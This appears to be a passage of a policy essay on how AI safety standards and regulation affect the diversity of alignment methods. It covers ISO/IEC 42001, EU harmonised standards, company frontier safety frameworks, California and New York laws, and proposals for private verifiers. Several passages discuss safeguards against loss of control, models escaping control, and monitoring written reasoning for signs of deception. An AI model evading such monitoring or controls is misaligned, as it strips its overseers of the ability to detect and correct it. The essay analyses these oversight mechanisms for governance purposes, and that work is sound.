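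Related publications have so far dealt mainly with testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside testers. Its *Call for participants* seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. Virkkunen has said that the Commission draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts and guides companies on evaluations and the time they require, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). There appears to be no companion report that defines the state of the art in safety mitigations, and no public decision on a developer that relied on an unconventional mitigation.

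Without either, much depends on the AI Office's staff. Officials who understand a new method can judge a developer's evidence for it. Otherwise, they have good reason to ask for the usual tests and safeguards. The chairs wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to pay enough to attract leading researchers. They also proposed a technical foresight unit, because they had found that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI.

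## ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards for high-risk AI

The Code of Practice applies to the few companies that develop the most capable models. Many more companies put AI into recruitment software, medical devices or customer service, and they use other standards. Any organisation can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Companies that sell high-risk systems in the European Union will also be able to use a set of European standards written for the AI Act.

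ISO/IEC 42001 does not require any particular alignment method, and neither does the draft of the first European standard. The European standards still in preparation are more likely to narrow the choice of methods. Several concern how to test a system, and EU law sometimes makes it cheaper to follow the standards than to use another method.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-based standard. Its seven clauses of requirements follow the same order as those in ISO's standards for quality and environmental management. A firm first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The firm then plans how to deal with risks, provides staff and other resources, carries out the plan, checks the results through internal audits and management reviews, and corrects problems.

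The planning clause matters most for safety. It requires the firm to set criteria for which risks it will accept, assess its AI systems against them and choose controls. The firm must also assess how the systems could affect individuals and society.

Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings, which include data, the life cycle of a system, information for users, and relations with suppliers. The controls include defining and documenting how the firm will verify and validate its systems, and giving people a way to report concerns. The firm may add its own controls and leave out those it does not need. It lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, with its reasons for including or excluding each Annex A control.

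ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) supports this process with guidance on managing AI risks, but it contains no requirements, so auditors cannot certify a firm against it. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets rules for the companies that audit and certify firms under ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI.

### One firm's certification

Suppose a company with 200 employees trains a language model to answer pharmacists' questions about medicines. Hospitals have begun to ask their suppliers for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the company decides to get one.

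The company identifies a wrong answer about a dose as its main risk, and decides to accept no more than one dangerous answer in 1,000 test questions. It trains the model with human feedback and records this as one of its measures to reduce the risk. It then compares its controls with Annex A. It leaves out the annex's controls on using AI systems because it supplies the model to others and uses no AI in its own work. It gives this reason in its statement of applicability. An internal audit finds that two test reports are missing, and the staff responsible repeat the tests.

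Outside auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready for a full audit. They then return to interview staff and sample records, checking whether the company tested each version before release, whether the right manager approved it, and whether anyone acted on complaints. If the company follows its documented plan, it receives a certificate, normally valid for three years with a shorter audit each year.

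A rival removes unreliable web pages from its training data, uses no human feedback, and accepts one dangerous answer in 50. It can receive the same certificate if it has justified that limit and applied it consistently, even though its model may be 20 times as likely to give a dangerous answer. An auditor could ask whether the limit fits the rival's own policy, but ISO/IEC 42001 provides no figure to compare it with. A hospital that sees both certificates learns that each supplier has a working process for managing AI, but it has to ask for the test results to find out which model is safer.

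### How certification could still narrow the choice

An auditor who has certified ten firms that use human feedback will know which records to expect, such as the instructions given to the people who compare answers and a measure of how often those people agree. A firm with an unfamiliar method has to explain which of its records are equivalent, which gives its managers a reason to choose the usual method.

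Purchasers can also push suppliers toward common safety methods. A hospital that asks only for the certificate leaves its supplier free to use any method, but purchasing departments often also send a questionnaire, which may be written for suppliers that use a common method such as refusal training.

Some techniques are also easier to document than others. A company that trains a model, tests it and then releases it unchanged has a fixed version to describe. If a model keeps learning after release, earlier test reports may no longer describe the current system. The company can still write a plan for testing the model continuously and limiting how far it may change, but that plan will be longer than one for a fixed model.

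ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO 14001, for environmental management, date from 1987 and 1996 and use a similar cycle of planning, checking and correcting. A firm that manages quality this way tries to remove unwanted variation from its work. This helps it improve a process it already understands, but it may also make an experiment look like a departure from procedure. Any harm is probably small in a factory with a proven process, but it could be larger in AI safety, where developers do not yet know which process to standardise. To show that certification has this effect on AI firms, researchers would need to compare the firms' safety methods before and after certification, ideally alongside those of similar firms that never sought a certificate.

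### From the AI Act to harmonised standards

A firm can ignore ISO/IEC 42001 if its customers do not ask for it. The AI Act gives less choice to providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act sets general requirements for risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For instance, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no percentage.

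European standards bodies supply the detail through JTC 21, a joint technical committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardisation and for electrotechnical standardisation. Under Article 40, restated in the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, authorities presume that a system that conforms to a harmonised standard meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. The presumption begins when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and ends if the Commission withdraws that reference.

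The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which says, "This standard changes everything." Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft circulated for comment in October 2025, shows how the standard was meant to fit with the others.

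| Standard | Subject | Articles of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 | Quality of data sets, bias | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1, with ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2, with ISO/IEC 23282 and prEN 18281 | Accuracy and robustness, including tests of language and vision systems | 15 |
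| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

The quality management standard thus gives a provider legal certainty about how it organises its work. Its draft covers the duty to monitor a system after sale and all of Article 17 except the paragraph on proportionality. It creates almost no presumption that the system itself complies, so a provider that follows it still has to show that the system is accurate, robust and open to human oversight.

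### Why Europe did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21's draft CEN-CENELEC standard borrows from the earlier ISO/IEC 42001. The draft's notes and tables suggest that the committee did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged because it lets a company set its own objectives for AI. The draft instead defines quality as compliance with the Act, which includes protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the notes, several of the draft's clauses modify ISO/IEC 42001 because the objectives rest on different criteria.

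A table at the end matches the clauses of the two standards. It shows no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for a provider's strategy for complying with the law, or for the chapter on operating a system, which includes monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents and controlling later changes. However, a passage in that chapter about correcting faults does come from ISO/IEC 42001. The pharmacists' supplier could keep much of its certified management system but would have to add these duties if its model became part of a high-risk system.

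These additions bring the draft closer to the law without prescribing a safety technique. The draft describes the Act's essential requirements as results to achieve or hazards to address, "without specifying the technical solutions for doing so". A provider can show that it meets each requirement by using harmonised standards, common specifications (rules the Commission adopts itself), other standards, or its own solution. As an example of the last option, the draft describes a maker of AI fall detectors that develops its own technical approach from a detailed risk assessment.

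A provider that chooses another standard or its own solution must justify its measures and give objective evidence that they meet the requirement, whereas one that follows a harmonised standard in full only needs to record which requirements the standard covers. In principle, the rule for alternatives is more lenient than an equivalence clause, because the provider must satisfy the law but need not match the safety of the standard method. But it is hard to prove that accuracy is "appropriate" without a benchmark, and an assessor will probably look for one in the harmonised standard.

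The draft also requires test plans with numerical limits or other verifiable measures. The provider chooses the limits, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001. The tests must be reproducible and follow best practices. The best-practice requirement may favour familiar tests, as it may under the Code.

### Tests and the cost of going another way

The standards on accuracy and robustness could narrow the range of methods much more, since they are meant to provide technical methods and ways of evaluating particular kinds of system. In a hypothetical example, medical question-answering system A answers 90% of questions correctly and 10% wrongly, while system B answers 85% correctly, declines to answer 14% and gets 1% wrong. A would score higher under a standard that counts only correct answers, but B would score higher under one that counts wrong answers, because it makes a tenth as many. The first measure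 would give providers little reason to make their systems more cautious. The committee could avoid this by requiring providers to report the rates of correct, wrong and declined answers and justify the balance between them for the intended use.

The legal incentive to follow the standards varies by product. For most of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education, a provider may assess its own system whether or not it uses harmonised standards. A provider that uses an unusual method then has to produce extra documentation and faces some legal uncertainty. Providers of biometric systems can avoid an outside assessment only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications in full.

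The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates a similar condition for some products that already have their own safety laws. Where such a law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer that follows the standards on everything except robustness, where it has a better method, would have to pay an outside body to assess the product and wait for the result. The law still allows the better method, but a small firm may not be able to afford the assessment.

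This condition is partly justified, because an outside assessor is most useful when a manufacturer departs from a method that others have examined. But the assessment costs the same whether the departure is an improvement or a mistake.

### Late standards and deferred duties

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products, because standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late being set up.

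The delay shows how much an outcome-based law can depend on detailed standards. In principle, a provider could have used its own evidence to show compliance with the Act from the first day, without any standard. Legislators decided that this would be too costly and uncertain for too many firms. If most providers wait for the standards before deciding how to comply, the methods in those standards will become the usual ones, even though the law allows others.

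Choices made in the first standards could also spread to later ones. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that would help firms comply with the AI Act and product-safety laws together. According to the preamble, these should build on the harmonised standards already published for each law. Reusing the same tests would spare manufacturers duplicate work, which matters most to small ones. But if the first robustness standard misses a type of failure, later standards in several industries could miss it too, unless their drafters re-examine the tests for each product.

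### A ban with a list of techniques

The Omnibus also gives a small example of how a rule about outcomes can come to favour particular methods. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material. A provider also breaks the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably.

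The article leaves the choice of safeguards open. Recital 12 of the preamble gives examples, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting its use and detecting abuse. The European Parliament and Council add that safeguards are adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

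The double condition makes new methods harder to justify. Suppose a developer finds a way to build an image model that cannot depict a real person's body realistically, and tests show that this works better than refusal training. The developer can demonstrate the result, but must also argue that the method aligns with the state of the art. A sensible regulator would accept that a method with better results has advanced the state of the art, but a cautious lawyer might still recommend adding refusal training, because it is on the list and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

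In *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the Irish law firm William Fry thinks a provider that relied only on its contract terms would find it hard to show that its safeguards were adequate, because the list includes usage restrictions as one measure among several. The firm also points out that the Commission's guidelines on banned practices are older than this ban, which makes the recitals an important source for now. Still, the list is broad, and a duty to prevent the output protects the public better than a duty to install any one item on the list. The harm is also easier to recognise than most of the dangers that concern developers of advanced models, so regulators can judge an unfamiliar safeguard by its results.

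### How specific the standards should be

In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026), a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for voluntary standards that differ by industry and come from flexible processes open to many interested groups. Yoo notes that several companies usually contribute to one AI product. One supplies data, another trains a model, a third adapts it and a fourth sells the result. They need standards to know what to expect from each other.

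He wants these standards to set performance requirements and specify what companies disclose about their data, their validation methods, their protections against attack and the level of risk they consider acceptable. Disclosing the level of risk would help the hospital choose between the two certified suppliers, because the hospital would learn that one accepts 20 times as many dangerous answers as the other.

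Yoo's approach to validation helps preserve a diversity of safety methods. He describes a standard for automated driving from the engineering association IEEE that identifies seven forms of validation, from formal mathematical methods and simulation to tests on closed courses and public roads. The standard separates 23 attributes that people can check by inspection from six that only real-world use can demonstrate. He concludes from this that AI models should undergo several types of testing. A fault that goes undetected in one type may show up in another.

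The main argument for more specific and more uniform standards is certainty. CEN-CENELEC argue that harmonised standards turn regulation into usable engineering practice and support a common European approach. Without them, two assessors could examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions. The hospital would also find it easier to compare suppliers if both used the same test. Yoo's preference for industry-specific standards partly meets this concern, because two suppliers of medical systems could share a test that would not suit a car.

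Yoo's argument for leaving the choice to the market is less convincing for safety. He claims that private standards have generally been better than government ones, but the two books he cites are about compatibility in broadcasting and bandwagon effects in high-technology industries. Buyers in those markets notice when products do not work together, but buyers of an AI model may not notice that it has a small chance of helping someone to harm a stranger, and most of that harm would fall on other people. Bandwagon effects can also lock in a standard without government involvement, because each new user joins the standard that others already use. Yoo accepts that private standard-setting can suffer from industry capture and races to the bottom, but replies that government standards have the same problems.

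He would judge acceptable risk against what would happen without the AI system, for example by comparing a self-driving car with a competent human driver. This works where the alternative is well documented, and any method that improves on the alternative can qualify. The comparison gives much less guidance about a rare catastrophe, for which neither the AI system nor the alternative has a usable accident record.

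The strongest reason to keep specific techniques out of European standards is that the standards take years to write. The Commission made its original request in May 2023, and the first standard appeared more than three years later. If replacing an outdated test took as long, a developer could train several generations of models to pass it in the meantime. Requirements for logs, version records and incident reports will probably stay useful for longer, so the committee can specify them precisely. For robustness, it could specify what a test has to demonstrate and how to report the result, and publish particular tests as examples, which are easier to replace.

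## Company safety frameworks and the US state laws built on them

The companies that develop the most capable models have moved faster than the European standards bodies and written their own standards. These standards, called frontier safety frameworks, are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. California, New York and Illinois now have laws that build on these frameworks.

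The frameworks have a similar form and list similar risks, but they contain little about how to align a model, and the state laws leave the choice of method to the developer. Pressure towards common methods is more likely to come from the officials, courts or private auditors who judge the frameworks.

### What the frameworks have in common

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Most follow the same four steps. The developer defines a capability that would make severe harm more likely, tests its models for that capability, adds safeguards if a model has it, and then decides whether to continue.

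OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High for weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have strong enough safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can reject it, and a board committee can reverse their decision. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of company frameworks with the EU Code, the Safety Advisory Group concluded that the reasoning version of GPT-5 had reached High, and outside testers attacked the safeguards to check them.

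METR found safeguards against misuse in all twelve frameworks and measures to protect a model's parameters from theft in eleven. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The risks they cover also overlap. Eleven companies include biological or chemical weapons, eleven include cyberattacks or malware, and six include AI that automates AI research.

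This agreement is weak evidence that the four steps are the best approach, because the companies did not arrive at them independently. They had METR's proposal, the Seoul commitments and each other's documents to work from. Most of the frameworks also predate California's law, so the law cannot have caused their similarity.

Later frameworks could become more alike if companies copy the same template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model text for an imaginary developer, written mainly to fit the EU Code and secondarily California's law. One sample threshold is a model that can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be sufficient and that the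 Code does not prescribe them, and it leaves blanks where a developer should justify its choices. But anyone may copy the text, and a small company could fill in the blanks and keep the rest. Many companies will need new material because the Code's safety chapter, in CSET's assessment, goes far beyond current industry practice.

### Where they still differ

The table compares three frameworks in their 2025 versions. Anthropic has since replaced its own.

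| | Anthropic (version 2.2) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold for biological weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon | Gives novices meaningful help with a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with no generative AI |
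| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who report to the board and a trust | The company's leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils (as described in version 2.0) |
| Evidence that a model will not escape control | An intention to develop ways of providing it | Five desired outcomes, such as a model that cannot carry out tasks autonomously | Continuing research, with provisional thresholds and no criteria for acceptable risk |

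The baseline affects how a threshold changes over time. OpenAI's 2021 baseline stays fixed as other AI products improve. If a developer instead compares its model with what rivals have already released, each release makes the next one look less dangerous.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The scores measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

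Commitments on security varied most, with scores from 0% to 74%. Amazon names its encryption standards, while xAI refers only to "appropriate information security standards". Scores for safeguards against misuse ran from 10% to 40%, and no company gave a measurable limit, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

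Measures against loss of control scored lowest among the safeguards, with a median of 6%. Most companies described research they hoped to do, so the twelve companies' frameworks give little information about whether their alignment techniques are converging.

The risk lists are a clearer case of lost diversity. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed. If a serious danger lies outside the usual categories, most developers could miss it.

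They also calculate that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If every company did this, their frameworks would be more thorough but also more alike. This similarity would do little harm in company governance, where other industries have tested the arrangements for decades. But there is hardly any leading practice for loss of control, so companies might all copy whichever company first writes down something specific.

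METR, Stelling and colleagues, and the Future of Life Institute did not measure how standards affect the diversity of alignment methods. A before-and-after comparison, like the one needed for ISO/IEC 42001, would require counting techniques and testing whether the same attacks or unusual situations make several developers' models fail. Researchers would need the tests because two techniques with different names can share a weakness.

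### Anthropic's rewrite

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. A marginal-risk clause also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival developed a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI had a similar clause. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses tie a company's standard to its competitors' behavior, so standards could weaken across the industry.

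Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It was a comprehensive rewrite built on "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" and "Risk Reports", according to the company's page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

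The company with the highest score in Stelling and colleagues' comparison withdrew one of its most demanding commitments by publishing a new version of its policy. The new version also provides for Risk Reports, which give outsiders a specific document to examine. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. But a reviewer who finds the risks too high can no longer invoke the withdrawn commitment.

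A self-written standard is very unlikely to lock in an alignment method, because a developer that finds a better one can change its framework within days. But the developer can just as easily change it because a rival is catching up. Even an unchanged framework doesn't prove that the company follows it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model parameters.

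### What the state laws fix

California's legislature first tried to regulate these developers in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that the bill would have required developers to have a safety plan and to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A duty of care lets developers choose their methods, but a court would probably have judged reasonableness partly by what other developers did.

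SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, keeps the plan but omits the duty of care. A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers required topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security and the risks from using models inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore require a company to explain a change like Anthropic's, but would not prevent it.

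The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a breach of the developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a breach. The penalty could discourage precise commitments. Suppose one developer promises that attackers will get past its safeguards in fewer than 1% of attempts, and testers succeed in 1.3%. Another promises "appropriate safeguards", and testers succeed in 5%. Only the first developer has clearly broken its promise, even though its model is safer. Its lawyers would probably advise vaguer wording next time, and advise against naming an alignment technique, since the company would then have to revise its framework before trying another. Vaguer frameworks leave developers free to change methods but are less informative.

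The clause most likely to disadvantage an unusual method, quoted by METR, requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer only has to describe its approach, so it could explain that it considered a common practice and chose something else. ISO/IEC 42001, the most obvious international standard, does not prescribe an alignment method. The reference to industry consensus carries more risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so a technique that most of them share could easily become the consensus.

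For example, suppose most developers look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A new training method makes a model more honest, but the model no longer writes its reasoning in a form people can read. SB 53 would allow a developer to use the method, but the developer's framework would have to address a consensus practice that the developer cannot follow. After an accident, lawyers for the victims could point to that part of the framework. A cautious company might keep the readable reasoning and give up the better method.

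New York's RAISE Act began with a stronger rule about results. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The reporting deadline is the same whatever alignment method a developer uses, but the office could have more influence on methods, because developers will watch which frameworks it criticises.

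Illinois followed with SB 315. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group in Washington, counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, calls these laws necessary steps but notes that they do not guarantee adequate frameworks. A developer that operates in all three states will probably write a single framework. If officials in one state interpret best practice narrowly, developers may follow that interpretation everywhere.

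The laws can also favour a technical approach in how they define which developers they cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 1047 used the same training figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, would almost certainly have fallen below that figure, although it beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, so its performance depended less on the amount of training. A training threshold regulates developers who use such methods more lightly, whether or not their models are safer. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead select companies by a measure such as their total spending on AI research.

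### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments first require developers to meet broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and make the requirements more specific as best practices emerge. The state laws resemble this half of the recommendation. The other half is close oversight of developers in the meantime. Regulators might require a safety case before each release, work permanently in developers' offices, and order a company to change practices that violate the principles.

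How specific a requirement should be depends on its subject. Schuett and colleagues think regulators can already specify what information developers must report about their models. They would keep requirements on preventing misuse abstract, because the best technique may change. Developers had mostly used human feedback to make models refuse harmful requests, but newer research suggested that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. Schuett and colleagues therefore want standards bodies to set an objective, such as a certain level of robustness against attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and to avoid too much detail even in voluntary standards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that company frameworks could contain more claims about outcomes if a safety case supported each one.

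The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, and the company frameworks provide some evidence on them.

| Assumption | Evidence from the frameworks and later events |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Supported: companies commit to no process for finding new kinds of risk |
| Many safety practices are new | Supported for loss of control, but much less so for security |
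| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Little direct evidence |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Supported by Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge to pause |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Supported by ARI, which also thinks developers have the deepest expertise |
| Regulators can judge practices better than they can write detailed rules | Uncertain, since vague frameworks are hard to judge |
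| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Plausible for the largest, doubtful for small ones |

Schuett and colleagues accept that the fourth assumption can support either principles or rules. If companies put profit before safety, a government may not want to trust them with broad principles, but the same companies would also look for ways around detailed rules. They recommend close oversight to address both problems. California's SB 53 gives developers the freedom that Schuett and colleagues recommend, but with much less oversight. Under their scheme, a regulator could reject a framework as inadequate, while California mainly checks whether a developer has published a framework and followed it.

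They think more detailed rules might be preferable if adequate safety measures existed, people outside the companies could invent new ones equally well, and legal certainty was a main aim. They do not believe all these conditions are met yet, but think specific rules are already possible for some measures. Security comes closest to having adequate measures. A government could require strong encryption of model parameters now and still let companies choose their alignment methods. They cite American nuclear regulation, which began with concrete rules and later moved towards principles. Regulators can change course in either direction, though companies may by then have built their equipment and training around the first set of rules.

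### ARI's case for binding federal standards

ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards for every large developer's framework. Each framework would have to cover five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. For each area, the developer would state how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, and what results would make it act. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

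ARI mainly argues that there are no standards if companies define safety on their own terms. Under its plan, developers would contribute their expertise, but the government would decide. Anthropic's rewrite supports this argument, because a company could not remove a safeguard that ARI's federal minimum required. The argument is stronger against the state laws than against Schuett and colleagues, who would also let regulators reject inadequate practices. The remaining disagreement is about timing. ARI wants the regulator to write binding minimums from the start and revise them on a fixed cycle, while Schuett and colleagues doubt that officials know enough yet to write detailed ones.

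Both could be satisfied if the first minimums were detailed on security and broad on alignment. ARI's plan allows for this, and some of its features would protect new methods. Developers would express thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results, which need not depend on how they trained the model. The regulator could never lower the required level of safety, but it could relax a technical standard if progress in AI safety allowed this without reducing the safety margin. Once the regulator had updated the standard, a developer could replace an old technique with a better one. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

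Other features would make unusual methods riskier to use. If one developer demonstrates a stronger measure, the regulator may raise the minimum for everyone. This spreads progress if the regulator requires the same result from other developers, but reduces diversity if it requires the same measure. ARI also proposes that developers halt further development or deployment during a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. Suppose a halt costs a company $200 million, and the chance of a dispute is 5% for a familiar safeguard and 30% for a new one. Choosing the new safeguard then adds $50 million in expected costs. The halt protects the public from an untested idea, but the company could avoid most of the expected cost by keeping a familiar safeguard that is no better. A regulator could reduce this deterrent by letting the developer continue with the familiar safeguard while examiners study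 the new one.

### Competing private regulators

Under Schuett and colleagues' plan and ARI's, a developer with a new method depends on officials who understand it. Clark and Hadfield wanted to attract more people and money to regulation, so they proposed a scheme of competing private regulators. Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Every AI developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which could be companies or non-profits and would each need a government licence.

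Clark and Hadfield distinguish licensed private regulation from self-regulation because an elected government decides what the rules must achieve. Their main example is commercial drones, whose AI models an attacker can fool with altered inputs. A government could set a maximum rate of crashes from such attacks. One private regulator might require special training for the models, while another might require a second sensor that the same attack cannot fool. Officials could then compare the crash rates of each regulator's customers and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose customers' drones crashed too often.

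The market depends on this comparison, which is much harder to make for the worst AI risks. If no model has yet helped anyone start a pandemic, every private regulator has a perfect record on that risk. Officials would have to judge the regulators' procedures instead, which requires the expertise that governments lacked in the first place. Clark and Hadfield cite private certification of medical devices and the approved regulators of British legal services as reasons for hope, but ordinary failures in both fields are common enough for people to learn from them.

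Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with private oversight of AI. SB 813, in its original form, was closer to a regulatory market. It would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. But certification was voluntary, whereas Clark and Hadfield would require every developer to have a regulator. AB 1405 began as a bill to register AI auditors, set rules for their conduct and let people report misconduct. A register can help exclude dishonest auditors, but it does not set a required outcome or reward auditors for inventing better tests.

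The original SB 813 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if they were certified, and so a reason to look for an organisation that granted certificates easily. Under ARI's plan, by contrast, passing an examination would never give a developer immunity or a presumption against liability.

### Would verifiers keep different methods alive?

Competition among verifiers could help a developer with an unusual method, because the developer would not have to convince one particular examiner. If each of five verifiers has an independent 30% chance of being able to assess the method properly, the chance that at least one can do so is 83%. But a developer with a poor method can also shop around, and it is more likely to find a careless verifier among five than if there were only one.

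Competition on price would push verifiers towards similar tests. Suppose verifier A charges $200,000 for a standard set of tests, while verifier B charges $1 million because it also designs experiments for each model. In one model out of 50, these experiments reveal a serious flaw that A's tests miss. If such a flaw would cause $500 million in damage, B's experiments prevent an average of $10 million in damage per model for an extra $800,000. But if both certificates satisfy the law, a developer that expects to pay less than 8% of any damage will save money by choosing A, so B must drop its experiments or lose customers.

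One remedy is to make verifiers pay for part of the damage caused by problems they miss. If A had to pay 10% of the damage, its expected cost would be $1 million per model, more than the cost of adding the experiments. ARI would give verifiers some protection from liability while the government examines the same risks, but would remove it once the public depends mainly on the verifiers' work. Liability would not necessarily preserve different tests, because courts often judge professional negligence against common practice. A verifier's safest course may therefore be to run the same tests as every other verifier.

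How developers and verifiers are matched may matter more. ARI expects the government to do all examinations at first, because no healthy market of verifiers exists. Once a market develops, each developer would choose one verifier for each area of risk, and the government would eventually assign a second. The assigned verifier would not have to attract the developer with a low price or an easy test. The government could also choose one whose methods differ from the first verifier's, although ARI does not propose this. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

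ARI would also have the regulator review any marked difference between two examinations. The review could affect a verifier's accreditation if the verifier had acted in bad faith. This would deter verifiers from approving a dangerous model to please a customer. It could also deter an honest verifier from using a new test, since a new test is useful only when it gives a different result. The regulator could limit that effect by repeating both tests on the model before investigating either verifier. It would be able to do this under ARI's plan because the government would keep conducting a share of the examinations in every area.

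## Capability tests as a measure of safety

A performance-based standard works only if someone can check whether a firm has achieved the required result. For advanced AI, the most important result is preventing catastrophes that have not happened before, so developers and regulators rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. These tests become outdated quickly, and small choices about scoring or software can drastically change their results. A law that named a specific test would also lock in those choices, and could influence which methods developers use even if it didn't require any particular method.

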